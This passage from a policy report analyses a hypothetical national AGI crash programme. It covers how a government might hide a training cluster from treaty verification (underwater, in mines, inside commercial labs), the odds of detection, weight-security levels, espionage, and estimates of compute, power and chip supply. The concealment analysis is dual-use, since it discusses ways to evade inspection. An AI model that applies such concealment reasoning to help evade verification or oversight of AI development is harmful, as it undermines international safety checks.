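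A government could also hide the data center underwater or in an old mine. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a training cluster with the computing power of 100,000 H100s could work underwater, and that outsiders would struggle to detect it once it was finished. The main obstacle is that large training runs need constant hands-on repairs, which are extremely difficult underwater and might give the site away. A cluster in an old mine would be easier to maintain, and the builders could pass off the construction as mining, but outsiders might find it more easily once it was running.

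Other work offers judgements instead of measurements. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research, including a group aimed at covert projects, and ranks them by informally weighing costs and benefits. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers training spread over many small sites and concludes that several methods together make it "highly unlikely" that it could stay secret. Barnett and Scher work at MIRI, whose case for a halt would be much weaker if cheating were easy. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and call the effectiveness of whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work "unclear".

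*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) calculates the chance that inspectors examining chips at random would detect a violation. If *k* of the world's *N* chips are being used for a violation and inspectors examine *n*, the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*n*. For a 90 per cent chance, *n* has to be about 2.3 × *N*/*k*. With 2.5 billion chips in the world and 100,000 in the secret project, inspectors would have to examine about 58,000 a year, or 580,000 if the project used only 10,000. But this works only if every chip has an equal chance of being examined, and a government with a secret cluster would keep inspectors away from it.

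The International Atomic Energy Agency aims for a similar level of confidence, about a 90 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a significant amount of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). No experiment can show what level is high enough. In 1963 American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how many inspections a ban on underground nuclear tests would need, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover those tests. An article in War on the Rocks argues that both sides' numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept.

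### A worked example

A project can give itself away in several ways, and a rival has to notice only one. If the signs are independent and a rival would notice them with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of noticing at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

The probabilities below are invented to show how the formula works. They are for one year of a project at a new site that the government built for it.

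| Sign | Multi-gigawatt site | Small site |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and cooling equipment | 95% | 10% |
| Power supply | 90% | 5% |
| Chip purchases | 80% | 15% |
| A leak or a spy | 70% | 20% |
| Researchers who stop publishing | 50% | 10% |
| **At least one sign** | **99.985%** | **48%** |

The large site goes unnoticed only if all five signs fail to expose it, and the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.50, or 0.00015. No single sign has more than a one-in-five chance of exposing the small site, but the chance that at least one does so within a year is close to even. Over three years it would be 86 per cent if each year were also independent.

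But the signs are not independent, because a project with excellent security would hide all of them better than a careless one would. Suppose half of all small projects are perfectly hidden, and the other half are twice as likely to reveal each sign as the table says. The average chance for each sign is unchanged, but the chance of noticing at least one in a year falls from 48 to 38 per cent. Even over three years, it could not rise above 50 per cent, because half of the projects would never reveal any sign.

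One sign can also lead a rival to others. Analysts who hear a rumour about a site will look harder at satellite images of it and ask about its power supply. A good cover story has the opposite effect, since it can explain the buildings, the electricity and the chips all at once.

### Hiding inside a company

A government could avoid building a new site by using data centres that a company already runs. Levin and Maas wrote in 2020 that a sprint to AGI might consist of secret support for private firms and might be spread over many places. The buildings would already be public knowledge, and the company could openly say that it was trying to build AGI. The government would only need to hide that it was directing the work and who would get the results.

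Outsiders already have trouble telling who uses a data centre. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry in its directory of data centres, estimates that one site in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of computing equipment, equal to about 199,000 H100s. Epoch AI based the estimate on satellite images, regulatory filings and the cooling equipment. It names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as "speculative". In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much. It also says that sites under 100 megawatts are easy to miss and could add up to a lot of compute.

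Intelligence agencies have had the same difficulty with nuclear programmes. According to Good Authority, a political science website, they were more likely to misjudge programmes that also produced nuclear energy, and collecting more information on larger programmes did not seem to solve the problem. Stricter inspections helped, even when inspectors checked only declared sites. No such inspections exist for commercial data centres.

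In the worked example, a commercial cover would make the first three signs useless to a rival, even at a multi-gigawatt site. The rival would still have an 85 per cent chance of noticing either the leak or the missing researchers. If only a small group at the company knew about the government's role, and the researchers kept their old jobs, the chance of noticing the leak might fall to 30 per cent, and the chance of noticing the researchers to 10 per cent. The chance of noticing at least one would then be 37 per cent, lower than for the small purpose-built site.

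Technology companies have kept government work secret before. The National Security Agency began collecting data from large American internet companies under its PRISM programme in 2007, and the public did not find out until Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. American securities law also lets the head of a federal agency exempt a company from the duty to keep accurate books when national security is involved. But Google joined Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, in September 2017, and the press reported it within six months. Thousands of employees protested, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

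An AGI project would probably fall between these two cases. PRISM needed the cooperation of a few lawyers and engineers at each company, while training a frontier model takes hundreds of people. Most of them could do their jobs without knowing who would control the finished model. They would be more likely to suspect something if the company withheld a very capable model from sale, or if officials began deciding which experiments to run.

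### Would there be rumours?

In 2020 Levin and Maas argued that neither the United States nor China had secretly begun a sprint to AGI, because AI research was so open that a project would have caused persistent rumours, and no credible person was repeating any. This was a reasonable inference at the time because AI labs published most of their important work, so other researchers would have noticed if a leading group had suddenly stopped publishing.

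When AI researchers stop publishing, it is now much weaker evidence of a secret government project. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training compute, and other frontier labs have become more secretive too. A researcher who stops publishing has probably joined one of these labs.

Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a secret project exists. If such a project had only a 10 per cent chance of avoiding rumours, hearing none should lower the observer's estimate to about 0.5 per cent. If it had a 50 per cent chance, the estimate should fall only to about 2.6 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a lack of rumours can still be evidence against a secret project, though much weaker evidence than it was in 2020.

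AI companies still leak, however. In November 2023 Reuters reported on Q*, an unannounced OpenAI project that some employees considered a breakthrough. Press reports later linked it to o1, which OpenAI released ten months after the leak. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) calls the industry's gossip "a surprisingly reliable source of information". A full-scale project would also be bigger than anything Levin and Maas had to consider in 2020, and groups such as Epoch AI now look for large data centres. Levin and Maas's inference is therefore still fairly strong evidence against a separate secret site with a large cluster, but weak evidence against secret government direction of an existing lab.

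### RAND's five security levels

A project that hid its existence from the public would still have to protect its model weights from foreign spies. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND set out five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Budget of one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | up to about $1,000 |
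| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | up to about $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | up to about $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies | up to about $10 million |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations | up to about $1 billion |

*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025) reports that Nevo believes a Manhattan Project for AI would need SL5. The attackers that SL5 is meant to stop may have more than a thousand staff and several years to work. They can recruit the project's employees, tamper with chips before delivery, or measure a building's power use and radio emissions to learn about the model inside.

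To stop foreign spies, the project would have to keep its weights on a network with no outside connection, in a guarded building with thick walls where nobody could bring a phone. Engineers would disable most communication at the hardware level, inspect devices regularly, and add electrical noise or random delays to mask what the chips were doing. They would also have to check key components for hidden flaws. Requiring two people to approve sensitive actions, as the National Security Agency has done since Snowden, would help against insiders. RAND found that AI labs could not yet reach SL5, the highest of its five security levels. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined state without government help.

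Not everyone on the project would have to live like this. Nevo says most work at a lab does not require direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. This matters for recruitment. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told Tschirhart and Stockton that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

SL5 would also limit what the project could do with its model, because the safest model would be one that very few people could use. Nevo says there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. Researchers have recovered part of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries, and a rival can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers.

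The need to protect the model's weights makes hiding the project inside a company less attractive. Ordinary commercial data centres provide the best cover, but they have many contractors, customers and network connections through which the weights could leak. If the government replaced the staff, cut the connections and posted armed guards, it would protect the weights better but draw attention to the site.

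### Gladstone AI's espionage findings

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI advises the US government, claim that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. They spent a year on their report and interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers, former intelligence officers and special forces veterans. In November 2024 they inspected a large AI data centre with some of the veterans, who thought they could disable a $2 billion site for at least six months with an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000.

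Hardware could also be a security risk. Most servers contain a small chip, called a baseboard management controller, that monitors temperature and power and keeps running when the server is off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 per cent of these chips. An intelligence service that could tamper with them might get into many data centres at once. Many transformers and other electrical parts come from China. A government project that bought the same equipment would have the same weaknesses, however well it vetted its staff.

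The public evidence supports a weaker claim than "almost certainly". Harris and Harris cite a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, Chinese hackers who used a stolen Microsoft key to read customers' data, and emails that tried to trick OpenAI employees into installing malicious software. OpenAI said its filters blocked the emails sent to employees' work addresses. These cases show that Chinese spies want the labs' secrets and sometimes get into large technology companies, but none involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. The claim that states regularly steal weights comes from unnamed insiders. Harris and Harris understandably blacked out many passages, including details of the attacks, so outsiders cannot check them.

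Harris and Harris say that most lab executives underestimate foreign spies. But a former OpenAI researcher told them that OpenAI's leaders understand the danger and don't care, because better security would slow them down and the government would hardly punish them for a theft. He added that this was a guess. If he is right, warnings alone will not improve security, and the government would have to require it or pay for it.

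Their evidence about China's intentions is weaker. They suggest that a 1-trillion-yuan investment in AI could be the first decisive step towards a national superintelligence strategy, but they cite a Bank of China announcement offering five years of loans and other finance to AI companies. That offer fits better with China's policy of spreading AI through the economy.

Harris and Harris also say that China's government may sometimes know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government does, because American agencies cannot legally spy on American companies. The voluntary tests that Trump ordered in June 2026 should narrow this gap, but only for models nearly ready for release. If Chinese spies are as well placed in the labs as Harris and Harris believe, a secret American project that recruited the labs' staff could recruit some of those spies too.

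## How many chips and how much electricity would it need?

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated that a national project could carry out a training run of up to 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for xAI's Grok 3, the largest training run known at the time. They calculated the figure in two ways, first from a budget and then from the number of chips they expected American companies to buy anyway.

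### From a budget to a training run

The budget is $244 billion a year for three years, their figure for Apollo's peak share of GDP.

| Step | Factor | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of $244 billion that pays for hardware | 0.8 | $195 billion a year |
| Three years, with chips 30% better value each year | 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 | worth $779 billion at the first year's prices |
| Operations per second per dollar (H100, 16-bit numbers) | 2.2 × 10^10 | 1.7 × 10^22 per second |
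| Gain from 8-bit numbers | 2 | 3.4 × 10^22 per second |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 0.4 | 1.4 × 10^22 per second |
| 100 days of training | 8.64 million seconds | 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP |

The fourth step depends on how many bits a chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but an H100 can process them twice as fast, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that major labs now widely train with 8-bit formats. The fifth step allows for utilisation, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other and complete only about 40 per cent of their theoretical maximum number of operations.

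Utilisation might be lower in a run this big. Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph calculated in 2024 that in a three-month run, moving data between chips starts to cut utilisation significantly above about 10^28 FLOP. Berg and Ho's run would be twenty times larger than that. Faster networks would help, but if utilisation fell to 20 per cent, the run's total compute would halve. The smaller budget of $122 billion that Stine's Apollo figures support would also halve it.

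The start date matters even more. The project could spend three annual budgets by the end of 2027 only if it began spending in 2025, and the last of those budgets buys 42 per cent of the compute. A project that began in January 2027 would have one year's money, enough for about 5 × 10^28 FLOP if every chip arrived in time. A 100-day training run would have to start by late September to finish that year.

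Berg and Ho's other method avoids this problem because companies have already been buying the chips. They multiplied Nvidia's data-centre revenue by America's share of the world's AI compute, and wrote off each year's purchases over four years. This gave an estimate of $99 billion of AI hardware in the United States in mid-2025. Adding projected purchases of about $230 billion a year gave 27 million H100 equivalents. The total is probably a little low because they left out Google's own chips, which made up about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity in mid-2024.

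They say that 27 million H100 equivalents would produce about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, which looks too high. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so at 40 per cent utilisation, a million of them would complete about 7 × 10^27 in 100 days, and 27 million would complete 1.9 × 10^29. The correction hardly affects the conclusion, because 1.9 × 10^29 is very close to their headline figure.

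### Is 7.4 gigawatts enough?

The power estimate has a more serious problem. Berg and Ho calculate that the 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), compared with New York City's average of 5.7 GW. They assume that a server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, that cooling and other losses add 10 per cent, and that chips become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. The first two assumptions give 1,400 watts per H100, which Aschenbrenner also uses in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Without the efficiency gains, 27 million H100s would draw 38 GW.

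Newer chips would reduce this, but probably not to 7.4 GW. That would require the average chip to do five times as much work per watt as an H100, which would take almost five years of progress at 40 per cent a year. Most of the chips in the estimate would date from 2025 to 2027. However, Berg and Ho's footnote also lists utilisation of 0.4 among the assumptions behind the power figure. If they multiplied the power by 0.4, as they did the compute, the figure would be 18.5 GW without that step.

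Power does not fall in proportion to utilisation, because a chip waiting for data still has to run its memory and its links to other chips, and the server's fans keep turning. When Imran Latif and colleagues measured an eight-H100 server during training in 2024, it drew up to 8,400 watts, or 82 per cent of its rated power. Applying that percentage to 18.5 GW gives about 15 GW, twice the published estimate.

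Other evidence also suggests that the project would need well over 7.4 GW. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, in data centres with 1.9 GW of capacity. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that 40 million H100 equivalents would need 29 GW. The table applies the power per H100 equivalent from these and other sources to 27 million H100 equivalents. Its last two rows exclude cooling.

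| Basis | Watts per H100 equivalent | Power for 27 million |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho, as published | 274 | 7.4 GW |
| Berg and Ho, without the utilisation factor | 685 | 18.5 GW |
| H100 servers with cooling | 1,400 | 38 GW |
| OpenAI's data centres, end of 2025 | 1,090 | 29 GW |
| AI 2027's forecast | 725 | 20 GW |
| Colossus 2 in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 860 | 23 GW |
| Meta's Hyperion, as planned for 2028 (Epoch AI) | 440 | 12 GW |

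Hyperion's figure is low because Epoch AI expects it to have much newer chips. Even a project that used only those chips would need 12 GW, not counting the power for cooling.

Berg and Ho concluded that power would not be a bottleneck, but this no longer follows for a single site. Their figure of 7.4 GW was below the 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity that American companies planned to install in 2027, whereas 18.5 GW is more than double that planned capacity. They also suggested enlarging a planned site at Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, with electricity requisitioned from nearby plants. That would have taken about 2 per cent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 per cent of Pennsylvania's. At 18.5 GW, it would take about 10 or 29 per cent, respectively.

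The cost is still manageable. Berg and Ho estimate that the power plants would cost $8 billion, which would rise to $20 billion for 18.5 GW. By 2025 some American developers were quoting about twice as much per kilowatt, which would bring the total to about $40 billion, but even that is small compared with the cost of the chips.

### Late 2026 against the estimate

The chips have arrived faster than Berg and Ho projected. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the growth of computing capacity at 2.6 times a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 52 million by the end of 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that 72 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 has gone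 to the United States. That share would give the country about 37 million, though some of the newest chips would not yet be installed. The United States therefore probably has close to the 27 million that Berg and Ho projected for the end of 2027, about a year early.

But no single site has close to that many. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in November was Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1.04 GW for computing equipment. Colossus 2 had 0.95 GW and OpenAI's site at Abilene had 0.82 GW. The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2.26 GW in 2028. The five largest planned sites add up to 9.1 GW, about half of what the 27 million would need. These figures are estimates, and Epoch AI expects four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

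Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, a site big enough for Berg and Ho's run would open around spring 2030. Even using their own power figure, it would not open until early 2029.

Linking several sites would be quicker. Microsoft built its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta to work together on one model. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the largest single site would have 3.7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028, enough for 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. The eight largest American sites in its projections would together have about 14.7 million. A government that took over all eight in January 2028, connected them and stopped their other work could finish a run of about 10^29 FLOP in April, if the sites opened on time and utilisation did not fall.

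A project therefore probably couldn't reach the full 2 × 10^29 FLOP by Berg and Ho's date, but a determined one could reach at least half that much a few months later. It would have to start preparing in 2027.

Berg and Ho's run would also be about 200 times bigger than those of the largest models of early 2026, which informal estimates put at around 10^27 FLOP. The biggest run that Epoch AI lists with a known size is still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A lab would have to do several trial runs of intermediate size first. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, that trend would reach about 3 × 10^28 FLOP at the end of 2027 and 2 × 10^29 in spring 2029.

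A project could also train for longer. The same 3.7 million H100 equivalents would perform nearly 8 × 10^28 FLOP in 300 days. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, but expects this trend to end around 2027, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a run started later can overtake one that takes too long.

### What pooling would gain

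Epoch AI's later estimates of who uses which chips imply a smaller gain from pooling than the fourfold or fivefold increase Berg and Ho estimated. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.74 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's superintelligence lab 1.00 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.62 million. Pooling all five would have given the project 6.1 million, or 3.5 times OpenAI's total. OpenAI was quadrupling its compute every year, and at that rate it would have reached 6.1 million alone in about eleven months.

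The project could take chips from other companies as well as the labs. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI estimates that the five labs used less than half of the 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents then running worldwide. If 72 per cent of those were in the United States, pooling all the American chips would have given the project between 5 and 6.6 times OpenAI's total. Berg and Ho's estimate is therefore about right for 2025. But the chips outside the labs are used to choose videos for Instagram, run smaller companies' models and serve cloud customers, so taking them would disrupt businesses that have nothing to do with AGI.

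The project could also stop serving customers. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly equally between research and running its products. A project that used all five labs' chips only for research would have had about seven times as much research compute as OpenAI. But the labs would have had no sales, so the government would have had to cover their costs.

Pooling compute may bring a smaller gain in future, because OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the rest of the industry. In Epoch AI's illustration, their combined share of world compute doubles from 20 to 40 per cent in two and a half years. If they split that share equally, each would have more than a quarter of US compute, and pooling all the compute in the country would give either company only 3.6 times what it had alone.

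A project cannot simply combine all these chips in one run, because each kind needs its own software and network. Google trains its models on its own chips, called TPUs, while Anthropic uses TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's chips. Engineers would probably use the Nvidia chips for one very large run and the others for experiments. This may not be a large loss, since most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Pooling chips might therefore help researchers test many ideas at once more than it helps them train one very large model.

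### From a Dutch machine to a finished chip

A project that wanted more chips than companies had already ordered would have to speed up a long supply chain, most of it outside the United States. The chain starts with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of machines that use it. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024, at around $200 million or more each. A government could outbid other buyers, but the German firm Zeiss needs many months to make and polish each set of mirrors that directs the light onto the wafer.

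Most of the machines for making AI chips go to TSMC's factories in Taiwan. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. It has since started making chips for Nvidia there, but in late 2025 it still had to send the wafers to Taiwan for packaging. A subsidy can pay for an American factory, but builders still need time to install hundreds of machines, and engineers need time to learn to run them without ruining too many wafers. A factory the government ordered in 2027 would be ready only at the end of a three-and-a-half-year sprint, or after it.

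Even in a working factory, a wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months. Packaging, testing and building the servers take weeks more. For a run starting in September 2027, TSMC would have to start making the chips by about spring 2027. The project could pay more to have its wafers made before Apple's, but that would not make the manufacturing itself much faster.

Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked on top of one another. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had sold its entire output for 2026. Making more memory requires more factories, which take years to build. AI companies have also driven up the price of existing compute. Epoch AI estimates that the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 per cent in early 2026.

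Packaging joins the memory to the processor by mounting both on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon that carries thousands of tiny wires between them. Packaging was Nvidia's main bottleneck in 2023, and TSMC has since greatly expanded its packaging capacity. TSMC also plans packages that hold more than twice as much silicon in 2028 as in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Money has sped up packaging more than any other part of chip-making, because a packaging plant needs less specialized equipment than a chip factory.

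A crash programme could therefore quickly change who gets the chips, but in its first two years it would struggle to increase how many the world makes. A priority order under the Defense Production Act would help with American suppliers, but it would have no legal force over ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC's factories in Taiwan or SK Hynix in South Korea.

### Getting the electricity

Data centres can be built quickly. xAI built the first part of Colossus in just over four months, and Epoch AI (2025) found that gigawatt sites can take two years or less. Connecting them to electricity can take longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power plants completed in 2023 had typically asked to join the grid about five years earlier. A federal order could shorten the wait for one favoured project, since much of it is paperwork and studies of how a new plant would affect the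 grid, but new transmission lines would still take years to build.

The equipment is scarce as well. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. GE Vernova expected to finish 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 GW, roughly four years of production at the rate it hoped to reach in 2026. Power transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and a large site, took an average of 128 weeks to arrive in mid-2025, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. They need a special steel that only one American company makes. The government could divert equipment that others have ordered to the project, but that would delay power stations elsewhere.

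There are ways around the queue. xAI brought truck-mounted gas turbines to Memphis instead of waiting for the local utility. Smaller turbines usually burn more fuel for the same output, though, and neighbours objected to the pollution. Berg and Ho point to Egypt, where Siemens and its partners built 14.4 GW of gas plants at three sites in under three years. That capacity is close to what a single-site project would need, but Siemens wasn't then facing a worldwide rush for turbines.

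Taking electricity from existing users would be faster than building plants, but the spare capacity is shrinking. PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states including Pennsylvania, held an auction in December 2025 to secure generating capacity for the year starting June 2027, and fell 6.6 GW short of its reliability target. A site at Homer City that took another 14 GW from that grid could cause blackouts on hot days. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be about 49 GW short of power by 2028. He is a market commentator who wants a federal energy plan, so his choice of figures may be one-sided.

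But shortages like these usually occur at peak times, and a training run can pause. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated in 2025 that the existing American grid could supply 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25 per cent by using less at the busiest times. If that is right, 18.5 GW spread over many sites is manageable. Epoch AI had earlier judged that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, limited first by power and then by chip-making. For a hurried national project, the main difficulty is getting enough power to one place, which is another reason to link sites that already have it.

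### China has the power but not the chips

A Chinese project would have more trouble getting chips than electricity. China built more than eight times as much new generating capacity as the United States in 2025, according to Heffernan's figures, but Bogaart and colleagues estimate that it has only about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute.

American export controls are a large part of the reason. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and many of the machines for making them, and in December 2024 it extended the restrictions to HBM. The Dutch government has never let ASML send an EUV machine to China. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, therefore prints its finest circuits with older machines that use longer-wavelength light and must go over the same layer several times, which is slow and produces more faulty chips. According to Epoch AI,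 SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC fits with the process it uses for Nvidia's newest chips.

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia makes the equivalent of 23 million. Memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. Much of its output in 2025 used stockpiled or smuggled Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and TSMC processor dies, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's domestic HBM supply in 2028 would raise that to only about 11 per cent.

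Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has chips equal to 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts for computing, or about 2,100 watts per H100 equivalent. Colossus 2 needs 860 watts per H100 equivalent. At Horinger's rate, 27 million H100 equivalents would need 57 gigawatts. China might be able to supply that much power, but it could not make the chips.

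China has access to more computing power than its own chip production suggests, because its companies also buy, smuggle and rent foreign chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents in spring 2026, while warning that nobody can be precise. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later estimated 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that, of the 8.8 million, 2.8 million would be in foreign clouds and about 65 per cent would be American-designed chips. A secret or hostile project could suddenly lose access to the rented chips. The other 6 million could complete about 4 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, if Chinese engineers could get 40 per cent utilisation from a mixture of chips whose software Epoch AI describes as bug-prone and poorly documented.

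That is more than the largest American site could do at the start of 2028. So if Beijing merged its companies' compute, it could match a leading American lab for one training run. China has far less compute than the United States overall, though, and could not match a project that pooled American companies' compute.

Washington could change this by allowing more chip sales to China. Since January 2026, exporters have been able to apply for licences to sell Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, to Chinese customers under certain conditions. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But Chinese regulators have told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Heffernan.

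In the longer run, Beijing wants to make EUV machines itself. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory, some of them former ASML staff, had finished a prototype earlier that year. The prototype filled most of a factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. Huawei coordinated companies and state institutes across the country. Some of the engineers worked under false names, and people involved called the effort China's Manhattan Project. The comparison fits this effort better than anything China is known to be doing on AGI, because the state is running it in secret with a single goal.

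The government wanted working chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources considered 2030 more realistic. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and its customers did not sell chips made with EUV until 2019. Chinese engineers can learn from ASML's solutions and hire people who worked on them, so they should need less time. They still have to make mirrors as accurate as Zeiss's, and then run the machines continuously in a factory. More money would let them try several designs at once, as Groves did, but each test depends on the results of the previous one.

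### If China attacked Taiwan

A war over Taiwan might persuade Congress to pay for a national project and the labs to accept one. It would also stop most of the world's production of advanced AI chips. Berg and Ho mention both effects. A Chinese blockade alone might be enough to stop production, because Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel and could lose power. Factories in Arizona could continue for a while, but they need Taiwanese engineers, materials and packaging. Samsung and Intel make advanced chips too, but Nvidia would need a year or more to redesign its products for their factories.

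A project that began in such a war would have to rely on chips already in the country. If the supply had stopped at the end of 2026, the United States would have had about 37 million H100 equivalents, more than Berg and Ho's project needed. Three-fifths would have been less than a year old, so they would have kept working for years. But the total would hardly grow, and a project could get more compute only by taking it from other users. This would make pooling much more attractive, though the war would be a bad time to begin a construction programme.

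China would be cut off as well. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that China's chip industry is more exposed to disruption than America's. Early in the war, the United States would keep its lead of about seven to one in compute. After several years, the lead would depend on which country had rebuilt its production, and China would at least have SMIC's factories on its own territory. American officials who expected a war might therefore want to buy as many chips as possible beforehand. If Chinese officials saw this and believed the chips were for a superintelligence project, they would have a reason to attack sooner.

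## What people, know-how and legal powers would it need?

A government that had pooled the country's chips would still need researchers who know how to train a frontier model on them, and the methods that AI companies keep secret from one another. It could pay for some of this, but companies and researchers can refuse, and American courts have hardly tested the government's power to compel them.

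### How many researchers, and from where

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness gives a figure of a few hundred core researchers, which is close to an estimate based on the credits for published models. GPT-4 credits 287 people and Gemini 1,254, most of whom probably each worked on one small component. If one in five led an important part of the work (this share is a guess), and five American companies have teams of that size, roughly 300 to 1,250 people in the country could lead parts of a frontier project.

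Many of these people are foreign. Harris and Harris say, without giving a figure, that a "large fraction" of frontier researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals. The think tank MacroPolo studied papers from a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38 per cent of the top researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, and 37 per cent in the United States. These figures reflect where researchers studied, not their citizenship, and they include university staff. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the first eleven researchers Meta announced for its superintelligence lab were all immigrants, seven of them born in China.

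Normally only American citizens can hold a security clearance, though officials occasionally give a non-citizen limited access to information up to the Secret level, one grade below Top Secret. A Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average in 2025, but officials can grant interim clearances sooner. Barring foreign nationals would not remove the risk of spying. Harris and Harris warn that Chinese intelligence also uses American citizens with family or money in China. A project that excluded everyone with such ties would lose many more of its best candidates.

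The Manhattan Project also had to weigh talent against security, and Groves usually put talent first. Enrico Fermi was legally an enemy alien for most of the year in which he built the first reactor. Hans Bethe, who had lost his university post in Germany under the Nazis' racial laws, led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. In July 1943 Groves ordered his security officers to clear Oppenheimer despite their objections to his Communist friends. Accepting such people made the bomb possible by 1945, but it also let in Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union.

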